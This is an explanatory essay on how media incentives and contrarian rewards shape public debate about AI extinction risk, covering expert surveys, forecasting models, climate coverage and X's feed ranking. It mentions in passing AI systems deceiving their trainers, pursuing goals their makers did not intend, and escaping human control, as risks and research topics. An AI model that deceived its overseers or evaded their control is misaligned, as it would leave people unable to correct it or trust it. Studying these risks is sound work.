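# Media incentives and the quality of public debate about AI risk

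## The AI risk debate, where it takes place, and how to judge its quality

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes large-scale harm, including the loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. In 2023, AI researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Much of the argument since then has taken place on podcasts, on social media and in the news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. His post on X drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

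Critics think that podcasts, platforms and newspapers make the public debate less accurate and shallower than it could be, because these venues compete for attention, and controversial and contrarian positions attract it. A contrarian position here is one that departs from what most members of a named reference group believe. The choice of group matters because an opinion may be ordinary on an AI company's safety team and rare among AI researchers at large. Anyone judging this criticism needs to know what the positions are and roughly how many experts hold each.

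### The positions

People in the debate often summarise their view as a p(doom), their personal probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

The most pessimistic participants think that building AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares put this view in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* outlines their argument, which starts from the claim that AI capability has no ceiling at the human level. They argue that once a system can rewrite itself, the goals its makers specified in training will no longer be the ones that matter. They add that nobody can inspect the system's plan, because engineers grow neural networks by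 training them rather than designing them part by part. Yudkowsky declines to put a percentage on the risk, but some insiders do, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two of the highest estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown comes first.

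A larger group of prominent researchers regards the risk as serious and its size as unknown. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance at more than 10% over the same period. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, without giving a number. These researchers see the uncertainty as one reason for caution, because humanity has never made anything smarter than itself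 and no one has shown a reliable way to control such a thing.

Others think the risk is too small to guide policy. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is the best known of them. Some argue that present methods will not produce systems able to overpower people. Others accept that such systems may come, but expect people to build them in steps and correct the faults along the way. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, some replied that the risk is low and the evidence for an AI catastrophe very weak, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. In the same poll, three professors of mathematics at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80% by 2050, and other respondents thought too little is known to give any estimate.

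Finally, some people want attention to go to the harms AI does now, such as fraud, biased decisions, surveillance and false information. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have argued for years that talk of extinction distracts regulators and journalists from these harms. Some also distrust the origin of that talk. Kohout (2026), in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, traces the headlines to ideologies that pervade the technology industry, where she has worked. Unlike the other positions, this one concerns priorities rather than odds, so someone can think extinction is a real possibility and still worry more, day to day, about deepfakes.

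### What surveys of experts have found

The longest data series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

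The general question on the risk asks respondents for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across this question and two variants that AI Impacts also used (1,489 answers in total), 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the political commentator Richard Hanania, puts the lower quartile of a December 2024 survey, evidently this one, at 1% and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. So about a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and about a quarter put it at 25% or more, which means neither a very low estimate nor a fairly high one is a fringe opinion among them.

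Near-certainty of doom is much rarer, judging by the previous survey round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) polled 2,778 researchers in October 2023. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their median answer to the general question was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Only about one respondent in twenty therefore answered 70% or more. AI Impacts found that nearly half of the respondents who thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones still put at least 5% on extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

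Between the two rounds, the median doubled while the mean rose by about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 1, 5 and 10, so a modest shift among respondents near the middle can move the median from one round number to the next. "Researchers now think extinction is twice as likely" would therefore be a poor summary of the change.

These figures have other limitations. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted did not respond. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers were 21 months old when they were published. Wording can also change the answers enormously. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the same chance to the automation of every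 occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts can check the effect of wording on the extinction question directly, because it assigns the three variants at random. It reports in its methods *FAQ* that all three had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. This is reassuring about the wording, but it is not evidence that AI researchers are good at forecasting an unprecedented event.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks a narrower question. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments). In the wave of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period, with AI as the direct cause. It then asked for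 the odds in two imagined worlds. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030; in the other, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Unfortunately, the institute's post gives medians without the spread around them, and the AI Impacts data suggest that the spread is more informative. The post's design is still useful, because two experts whose estimates of the risk this century differ by a factor of five may agree on how dangerous very capable AI would be and disagree only about how soon it will arrive.

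A third kind of survey compares AI risks with one another. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose from a list of 24 the three areas of risk that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The same panel judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. This result is less alarming beside the institute's than it sounds, because the definition of a catastrophe was broad. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

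Other surveys also show researchers worrying more about nearer problems. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents felt substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, cited by Portfolio, 3% named existential risk as their main worry in answer to an open question. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most of the 103 researchers polled by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 saw the major risks in how people use AI and in its effects on society. Yet 30% of them also found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. A reporter could therefore draw on much the same people for a truthful story headed "experts fear extinction" or one headed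 "experts have other worries".

The figure of 10% needs particular care, because it recurs throughout the debate with different meanings.

| Figure | Who gave it | What would happen | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (median) | AI researchers, AI Impacts | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date |
| 10% (median) | Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, if progress by 2030 is rapid | 2100 |
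| Over 10% | Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Over 10%, for each of 18 risks | The 272-expert panel | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable social damage | 2030 |

In a 2025 survey on why experts disagree about AI risk, Severin Field asked AI experts how well they knew the main concepts of AI safety and how they reacted to its arguments. He found two clusters, people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the concepts. This may be because they have not met the arguments, or because they found the field unpersuasive at first sight and so did not learn its vocabulary. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it was taken at a single point in time.

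### How the venues earn their money

Social media platforms sell advertising, and the longer users stay, the more advertisements a platform can show them. Platforms therefore have a financial interest in engagement, meaning measurable audience actions such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Some platforms pay part of their advertising revenue to the people who post.

Podcasts also sell advertisements, commonly at a price per thousand downloads, and those on video platforms may receive a share of the advertising revenue there. Many also offer paid subscriptions or live events. News outlets rely on some mix of advertising, subscriptions and donations. On the Media, the weekly public radio programme that released the podcast episode *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* in September 2026, requests donations on the episode's page.

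Newsletters combine several of these incentives. Hanania's article on AI doom asks readers for an email address halfway down. Its sponsor is the AI company Mechanize, and Hanania gets credit for each person who applies through the links in Mechanize's job advertisements. Kohout's article appeared in a newsletter below an advertisement for the newsletter founder's speaking tour, and the tour's proceeds fund the newsletter's work.

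An outlet funded by advertising earns money even from a reader who clicks once in anger and never returns, but one funded by subscriptions or donations needs people to value it enough to keep paying. That may encourage the outlet to be reliable, or to tell a loyal audience what it already believes.

### The charge, premise by premise

In its full form the charge against the media has five premises:

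1. Venues earn more when they hold more attention.
2. Conflict, alarm and novelty attract more attention than careful explanation does.
3. Speakers adapt to this, or else hosts, editors and ranking systems select the speakers who already suit it.
4. The accuracy and depth of the debate fall as a result.
5. The public ends up with worse beliefs about AI risk.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Accounts and advertising rates can show how a podcast makes money, but not whether its guests distort anything. Click data can show that alarming headlines spread, but those headlines may still be true. A poor debate may also do its audience no harm, if people discount what they hear or get their beliefs elsewhere.

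Media incentives could shape the debate through adaptation or selection. If speakers adapt, some of them say things they would not otherwise say, and one can look for the change in a single person over time. If hosts and algorithms select, every speaker may be sincere, but the invitations go to people whose views make good listening, and a rare position may be easier to market than a common one. Finding no one insincere therefore does not refute the charge that incentives shape the debate.

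The charge also implies that the debate is worse than it would be if venues earned their money in some other way, but critics often don't describe that alternative. A quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, so even a flawless debate would contain sharp conflict and some frightening claims. Finding these on a podcast is therefore not evidence of distortion unless the podcast contains more of them than expert opinion does, or handles them worse.

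These premises also don't determine whether coverage will exaggerate the risk or downplay it. "AI will kill everyone" and "it is all hype" are both simpler and more quotable than a median with a wide spread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in mid-2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. One might expect the public to give a higher figure than experts if the media mainly inflated fear. This is only one question, about a much smaller harm than extinction, and the panel answered it before the wave of coverage that September. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that alarm is the only distortion that needs watching.

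### Four standards of quality

"Worse" needs a definition as well. Four standards cover most of what the critics have in mind.

A debate is accurate when what people say matches the facts, including facts about what experts think. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" an estimate of more than 10% that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". In the article itself, only Hubinger gives that estimate, and it covers the next decade, into 2036. The summary combined his estimate with a deadline from Coxon, who referred to the end of this decade in a sentence that gave no percentage.

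A speaker is well calibrated if the events they predict happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the things they give a 70% chance come true. A single forecast can rarely test this, and if human extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts about it. In practice, one can only check a speaker's calibration on nearer and more frequent questions, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year, and then decide how far to trust the speaker's calibration on extinction.

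Depth is how fully a debate gives the reasons for each position and answers objections to them. A deep debate gets to the cruxes, the claims that would change somebody's mind if they were settled. The speed of AI progress is evidently one crux. Another is whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, as some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected in their written comments. A debate in which each side only states its p(doom) addresses neither crux.

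Opinion is fairly represented when the audience learns who holds a position, how common it is in the relevant group, and under what conditions people hold it. Giving two positions equal standing when expert opinion is lopsided (false balance) breaks this standard, and so does presenting a selected group as typical. The campaigning organisation Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI laboratories, several of whom spoke openly of extinction. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade states that it found them through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. The interviews are fair evidence of what some insiders think when they include that disclosure, but a clip that circulates without it encourages viewers to conclude that insiders in general think the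 same.

Civility is separate from all four. A rude exchange can be accurate and deep, and insults do harm mainly when they take up time needed for giving reasons or drive knowledgeable people away. Agreement is separate too, since people who agree because they have all read the same thing add no evidence to it. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their agreement probably reflects shared training data, including the published expert surveys, and Kauk warns that it may suggest a consensus that does not exist among humans.

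A forecaster can be accurate on one prediction and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a podcast guest says, with 95% confidence, that AI will pass some milestone within a year, and it does. The guest was accurate, but judging his calibration requires the rest of his record. Suppose he has made twenty such claims at 95% confidence and twelve came true. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. His score is 0.36. Someone who had said 60% every time would have scored 0.24, and someone who had said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The guest did worse than a person who claimed to know nothing, though a clip of his correct prediction would still make him look like a good forecaster.

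Confident dismissal benefits from the same effect, and more reliably. If Hinton's 10% per decade were right, and the risk were spread evenly over time, a sceptic who said every year that AI would not wipe out humanity would still have about a 95% chance of an unbroken record after five years. An audience could learn almost nothing from that record about whether Hinton or the sceptic was right.

Suppose four courteous experts on a panel agree that AI brings both opportunities and challenges, that society needs a conversation, and that regulation should be sensible. The panel is accurate, because they have said nothing false, but it lacks depth, and its calibration can't be assessed because nobody made a forecast. It may also misrepresent the experts' opinions, if their estimates of the risk are as far apart as 1% and 50% and they were too polite to say so. An attention-driven show that made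 two of them argue about those numbers would have served its audience better, so conflict does not always make a debate worse.

The last case is a quotation that misleads even though every word is correct, so a fact-checker who compared it with the recording would find nothing to correct. A journalist could report that Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within ten years "not an unreasonable estimate" but leave out that he said in the same remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Readers would then take the figure for a measurement. Selective quotation can also make someone sound less worried than they are. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at no less than 10% and calls that an absurdly high number, meaning that it is far too much risk to run. If an article quoted only "absurdly high" under a headline about inflated fears, readers would take him for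 a sceptic.

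## Why taking a contrarian position can pay

### What makes a position contrarian

Calling a position contrarian means only that it differs from the majority view in a particular group. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020), in an *Addendum* to their research on climate coverage, point out that the word implies nothing about a person's expertise or politics. It also doesn't imply that the person is wrong or insincere.

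Some contrarians dissent because of evidence and others because dissent is rare. An honest dissenter should change her view in response to new evidence, but not because the rest of the group comes to agree with her. Someone who chose a position because few people held it has a reason to drop it once it becomes popular. Until then, both may say the same things, so an audience often can't tell which kind of contrarian it is listening to.

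A contrarian position is also different from a controversial or extreme one. If a group splits evenly over whether AI will cause a catastrophe, the question is controversial, but nobody in the group is a contrarian. A position is extreme if it lies far along a scale, so a p(doom) of 99% is extreme whoever gives it. But in a room where most people say 99%, someone who says 40% is the contrarian.

Yudkowsky's view is common at his own Machine Intelligence Research Institute but contrarian among AI researchers in general. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only about one in twenty researchers put the risk at 70% or more. The comparison is rough, because he predicts extinction if someone builds AI much more capable than people, and the survey question has no such condition.

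LeCun is a contrarian compared with Hinton and Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winners, but his views are much more common among AI researchers in general. About a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less, so he is in a minority on the size of the risk. Few name extinction as their main worry, so he is close to typical in worrying more about other things.

A lab employee who predicts extinction as confidently as Marcus Williams is a contrarian among AI researchers, though perhaps not on his own safety team. Palisade hand-picked its interviews, so they can't show how common such forecasts are on that team.

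How much a commentator gains from a contrarian position usually depends most on what others competing for the same audience are saying. A warning that AI could cause extinction is familiar on a podcast about AI safety but novel on one about investing in start-ups. A sincere expert can therefore be a contrarian on the second podcast but not the first, without changing her mind.

### Ten commentators and ten units of credit

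Commentators can gain from taking a contrarian position even when nobody believes it. Suppose ten commentators have studied the same question and all think outcome A is 80% likely and outcome B 20%. Each must name one outcome, and those who prove right share ten units of credit equally. The credit might stand for attention or new subscribers.

If nine say A and one says B, the nine have an 80% chance of splitting the ten units, so each expects 0.8 × 10/9 ≈ 0.89 units. The one who says B has a 20% chance of getting all ten and expects 0.2 × 10 = 2 units.

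| Number saying A | Number saying B | Each A-sayer expects | Each B-sayer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.80 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.67 |

When nine people say A and one says B, each person saying A expects 0.89 units. One of them would gain by switching, because two people saying B would expect 1 unit each. At eight to two, everyone expects 1 unit and no one gains by switching. Another person who switched from A to B would be one of three and expect 0.67, and a person who switched from B to A would be one of nine and expect 0.89.

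All ten still think A is 80% likely, but none of them has said this, so the audience sees a disagreement that does not exist. Since eight of the ten say A, a listener who heard them all could work out the right figure by counting. That is impossible after hearing only one of them, or a debate between one from each side.

The example assumes no penalty for being wrong. If everyone who proves wrong loses one unit, a lone B-sayer still expects 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, but a second person would be worse off joining him, so nine people say A and one says B. With a penalty above two units, even the lone B-sayer would do better to say A, so this kind of contrarianism does best where audiences forget mistakes.

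Letting the commentators state probabilities would not solve the problem if the credit still went to whoever came closest. If nine say A is 80% likely and one says 81%, she beats the rest whenever A happens. She expects 8 units, compared with 1 if she had also said 80%. The others then have a reason to go higher still, until someone finds it worthwhile to go low and collect all the credit if B happens. According to CXO Advisory's summary, a 2007 paper by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler finds more generally that forecasters who want to beat one another rationally state extreme probabilities, and so look overconfident. A scoring rule that rewards each forecaster on her own record, whatever the others say, removes this pressure.

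### Models of forecasters' incentives

The example of the commentators is a simplified version of a model that Laster, Bennett and Geoum, three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, presented in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999). They wanted to explain why many economic forecasters regularly depart from the average forecast, even though anyone can look it up and it beats almost every individual forecaster. They suggest that forecasters serve both intensive users, who monitor a forecaster's performance closely, and occasional users, who go to whoever did best last time.

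In the model, everyone knows the true probability f(x) of each outcome x. A firm whose forecaster gets the outcome right receives publicity worth P, which it shares with everyone else who got it right. If n(x) forecasters predict x, each of them expects P·f(x)/n(x). Forecasters move towards outcomes where this ratio is high, and they stop when it is the same everywhere. With N forecasters in all, that happens when

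n(x) = N·f(x).

With ten forecasters and an 80% chance of A, this gives the eight-to-two split. As a group, the forecasts then match the true odds, although no individual forecaster reports those odds.

Most employers also care about accuracy. Laster and colleagues therefore subtract from each forecaster's pay an amount that grows with the square of the error, and the split becomes

n(x) = P·f(x) / (k + r·x²).

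Here x is the distance from the expected value, r is the weight the employer puts on accuracy relative to publicity, and k is set so that the number of forecasters totals N. A larger r draws forecasters towards the expected value. If employers differ, those who care most about publicity employ the forecasters furthest from it.

To test this, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that 129 firms gave to the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators between 1976 and 1995. They expected industrial corporations, which forecast for their own planning, to stay near the consensus, and independent forecasters, who need to attract clients, to stray from it. Independent forecasters were on average 0.82 percentage points away from the consensus, compared with 0.37 for industrial corporations. The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in how far forecasters strayed,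 but less than 1% of the variation in direction. Forecasters with more to gain from publicity strayed further both above and below the consensus, and were not consistently more optimistic or pessimistic than the others.

This supports the model but doesn't prove that anyone deliberately skewed a forecast. People with unusual opinions may prefer to work for themselves, or independent forecasters may have poorer methods. Independent forecasters also had the largest errors, which fits all three explanations.

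The model fits AI risk imperfectly because its contrarians must occasionally be right to be rewarded, and nobody would be left to reward a correct prediction of human extinction. Laster and colleagues mention an alternative that doesn't require correct predictions. They call it the Rolodex hypothesis, after the card index in which journalists kept their contacts. A forecaster known as a permanent optimist or pessimist gets a call whenever someone wants a view from that end of the range, so the forecast brings publicity as soon as it is made. This mechanism seems more likely to apply to p(doom) figures. Such forecasters should stay on the same side year after year, and Yudkowsky and LeCun have both done so, but sincere conviction would produce the same pattern.

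Contrarianism is not always rewarded, however. In *Strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) compare two theories of strategic forecasting. In one, forecasters compete in a winner-take-all contest, and their forecasts end up too far apart. A forecaster can set herself apart from the crowd by moving slightly away from her best estimate, and she is still almost as likely to be right because a bell-shaped probability curve is nearly flat at the top. She therefore gives too much weight to what only she knows.

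In the other theory, forecasters want the market to think they are well informed. If the market takes their forecasts at face value, they shade them towards what people already expected. Roughly speaking, a surprising forecast is more likely to come from bad information than from good, so it makes the forecaster look less competent. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines both motives in a single model.

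Whether people have more reason to stand out or to fit in depends on who employs them or buys their work. Suppose a junior researcher looking for a permanent post and a podcast guest with a book to sell both privately put the risk of extinction at 30%. The researcher might be tempted to say 10%, the median in the AI Impacts survey, and the guest to say 60%. Podcast listeners would then hear a higher estimate than either of them believes, and people at the researcher's seminars would hear a lower one.

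### Fame, luck and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of whether attention goes to accurate experts. He followed 284 experts for two decades and collected some 82,000 predictions, according to Marquette University Law School. The experts assigned a probability to each possible outcome, usually three per question, according to the writer Jonah Lehrer, and Tetlock compared their answers with what happened. In *How accurate are your pet pundits* (2010), Tetlock says he wanted to test whether newspapers and broadcasters weed out pundits with bad records or cater to popular prejudice, in which case more famous pundits could even be less accurate. He concluded that the second view was closer to the truth.

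Accounts of Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* disagree about which trait mattered most. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that fame was the only consistent difference between better and worse forecasters, and that doctorates, experience and access to classified information made almost no difference. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says thinking style mattered most. "Hedgehogs", who extend one big idea to everything, forecast worse than "foxes", who know many small things and change their minds more readily. Both accounts can be right if the media prefer hedgehogs, and Tetlock evidently thinks they do. He says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that an expert who wants a lot of media attention should not be diffident.

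This is good evidence that fame is a poor guide to accuracy, but weaker evidence about contrarians, because a confident pundit may hold conventional views. In the same interview, Tetlock gives the example of the 2016 US presidential election. The best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. The overconfident experts agreed with the majority about who would win but were too sure of it. Fame may also make people worse forecasters by encouraging them to speak about subjects they know less well.

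Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, analysed forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's survey of about 50 economists between July 2002 and July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction (Keohane 2011, *That guy who called the big one?*). Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme predictions, six, missed the actual outcomes by 41.5%, while the other experts missed by 17.4% on average (Denrell 2013, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*).

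Suppose a disaster happens in two years out of twenty. A cautious forecaster never predicts one and is right in eighteen years. A reckless forecaster predicts one in ten of the years, chosen more or less at random. He catches one of the two disasters and raises nine false alarms, so he is right in only ten years. But only he can say that he saw a disaster coming, and a producer would introduce him that way.

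Real audiences seem to fall for this. Denrell reports that economists whose contrarian predictions came true once or twice gained a reputation for wisdom, although they were wrong more often than not. He also reports that in follow-up laboratory studies, people remembered the successes of those who made wild bets. One such economist, Sung Won Sohn, raised his forecasts for growth and inflation after a clothing company told him it couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He came first in the survey for 2005, after coming 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rankings.

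It is unclear whether Sohn and his colleagues were being strategic. Denrell chose this survey because he thought its participants, unlike television pundits, had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But Laster and colleagues name the Wall Street Journal's survey as a source of publicity for forecasters, since the newspaper writes a separate article about the most accurate participant. Denrell and Fang's own explanation, as summarised in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that irrational forecasters overreact to the signals they receive and so make more extreme calls. A correct bold call is poor evidence of skill whether the forecaster was overreacting or being strategic.

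This result may not extend to catastrophes, because three years of growth and inflation forecasts contain few disasters and a measure of average error gives no special weight to missing one. Nouriel Roubini warned in 2006 that a housing bust would drag the United States into recession. He later predicted that oil would stay below $40 throughout 2009 (it ended the year near $80) and that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year (it closed above 1,115). His average accuracy looks bad, but a bank that had acted on the 2006 warning could have put up with several false alarms afterwards, because the precautions would have cost much less than the crisis did. People who warn of AI catastrophe can fairly make the same argument for precautions, though it doesn't show that their probabilities are right.

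### What the climate comparison shows

In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) tried to measure how much media attention climate contrarians get. They compared 386 prominent contrarians, who reject the consensus that climate change is happening and that humans are mainly responsible, with the 386 most-cited climate scientists, counting how many of roughly 100,000 English-language media articles mentioned members of each group. Because many of the contrarians were politicians or business people, they repeated the count for the 224 who had at least one scientific publication on the subject and the 224 most-cited scientists.

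| Sources and people | Articles, contrarians | Articles, scientists | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources, 386 in each group | 26,072 | 17,530 | Contrarians, 49% |
| 30 mainstream outlets, 386 in each group | 2,482 | 2,463 | Contrarians, 0.8% |
| All sources, 224 in each group | 16,670 | 15,896 | Contrarians, 5% |
| 30 mainstream outlets, 224 in each group | 1,619 | 2,235 | Scientists, 38% |

(Petersen and colleagues describe the third gap as 1%, but their own counts give about 5%.)

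The 49% figure is the one most likely to appear in arguments about media bias, but it is weak evidence. Two of the three sources for the list of contrarians were a register of speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, which opposes the climate consensus, and a database that campaigners keep of people they accuse of spreading disinformation. People get onto such lists by speaking up in public. Scientists got onto the other list because other scientists cited them, which can happen even if they never talk to a journalist. In their addendum, Petersen and colleagues state that they did not aim to measure how being a contrarian affects visibility, and that merely showing the contrarians to be more visible would be "tautological" given how they chose the groups. The count also includes articles that mention a contrarian only to criticise them.

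The contrarians' lead in media attention comes largely from people who are not scientists and from outlets outside the mainstream. When Petersen and colleagues compared only published researchers in the 30 mainstream outlets, the lead reversed. Contrarians still got far more attention than their research record would predict, averaging about 15 media articles per scientific publication, against about one for the top scientists. These results suggest that a person with few credentials and an unusual message does best where no editor checks the credentials, so blogs and independent podcasts would be the natural place to look for the same effect in the AI debate.

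Petersen and colleagues cite surveys that put climate contrarians at a few percent of scientists, so giving both sides equal coverage misleads the public about expert opinion. AI researchers have no comparable majority view on extinction risk, and a newspaper that gave equal space to someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% would represent the field about as well as two people can.

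### When contrarians are useful

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an unpopular opinion does harm whether or not the opinion is true. It may be true or partly true, and even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget the grounds for their own beliefs. Mill's last point bears on the depth of the AI debate, because researchers who never meet a competent sceptic or pessimist get no practice in answering one.

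The philosopher Philip Kitcher made a more mathematical case in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can do better if its members do not all pursue the most promising theory. Suppose ten researchers are trying to solve a problem. There is an 80% chance that the solution lies along route A and a 20% chance that it lies along route B, and each researcher on the right route has an independent 50% chance of finding it. If all ten take route A, the chance that somebody succeeds is 80%. If two take route B instead, it rises to 95%.

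If ten researchers each chose the route more likely to succeed, they would all take A. But if they want credit, and everyone on the successful route shares a prize, one of them will notice that route B is empty and move there. This raises the community's chance of success to about 90%. The researchers' desire for credit therefore brings the community much of the way to a sensible division of labour without anyone planning it.

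The motive that led two commentators to predict outcome B is useful here, because it leads a researcher to take route B and do work that nobody else was doing. The commentators added no information by predicting B. They also had to claim in public that B would happen, while Kitcher's researcher can openly believe that route A is more likely to succeed. The defence therefore supports investigating a neglected possibility much better than it supports predicting one. It gives little support to a guest who repeats a number, but it does support a sceptic who designs tests that show where AI systems fail, or a pessimist who builds an experiment in which a model deceives its trainers. Others can check the results of both and learn from them even if the person who did the work is wrong about extinction.

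AI risk was once a fringe concern. When Yudkowsky co-founded the forerunner of his institute in 2000, very few AI researchers took extinction risk seriously enough to work on it. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about half of the researchers gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance. An editor who refused to print views so far from the mainstream in 2005 would have kept readers from an argument that Hinton now makes on the BBC.

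But examples like this one come from the same kind of selection that Denrell warns about, because people forget the many fringe concerns that never became respectable. Growing support among experts also doesn't show that this concern is correct, since it is still untested.

Tetlock criticizes hedgehogs, people with one big idea, but he says in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that they are over-represented among those who made the most far-sighted predictions, even though they are less accurate on average. That is a reason to ask hedgehogs about possibilities that others have missed, and to ask somebody else for the odds. An interviewer would probably learn more by asking Yudkowsky how an AI system could escape human control, or LeCun why he expects present methods to stall, than by asking either of them for a percentage.

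## How feeds and headlines reward alarm and conflict

Most large social platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders a user's feed by the predicted probability that they will act on each post. Headlines and video titles matter too, because someone who doesn't click never reaches the argument. If alarm and conflict attract more clicks and replies than careful explanation does, alarming and quarrelsome material about AI risk will reach more people through both feeds and headlines.

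### How X ranks posts

X is the easiest platform to examine, because it is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). When a user opens the default "For You" feed, the system goes through four steps:

1. It collects a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
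2. For each candidate, a model predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, copy its link, block its author and so on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, counts about sixty such predictions.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the totals, for instance to stop one prolific author from filling the feed, and shows the 35 or so posts that come out on top.

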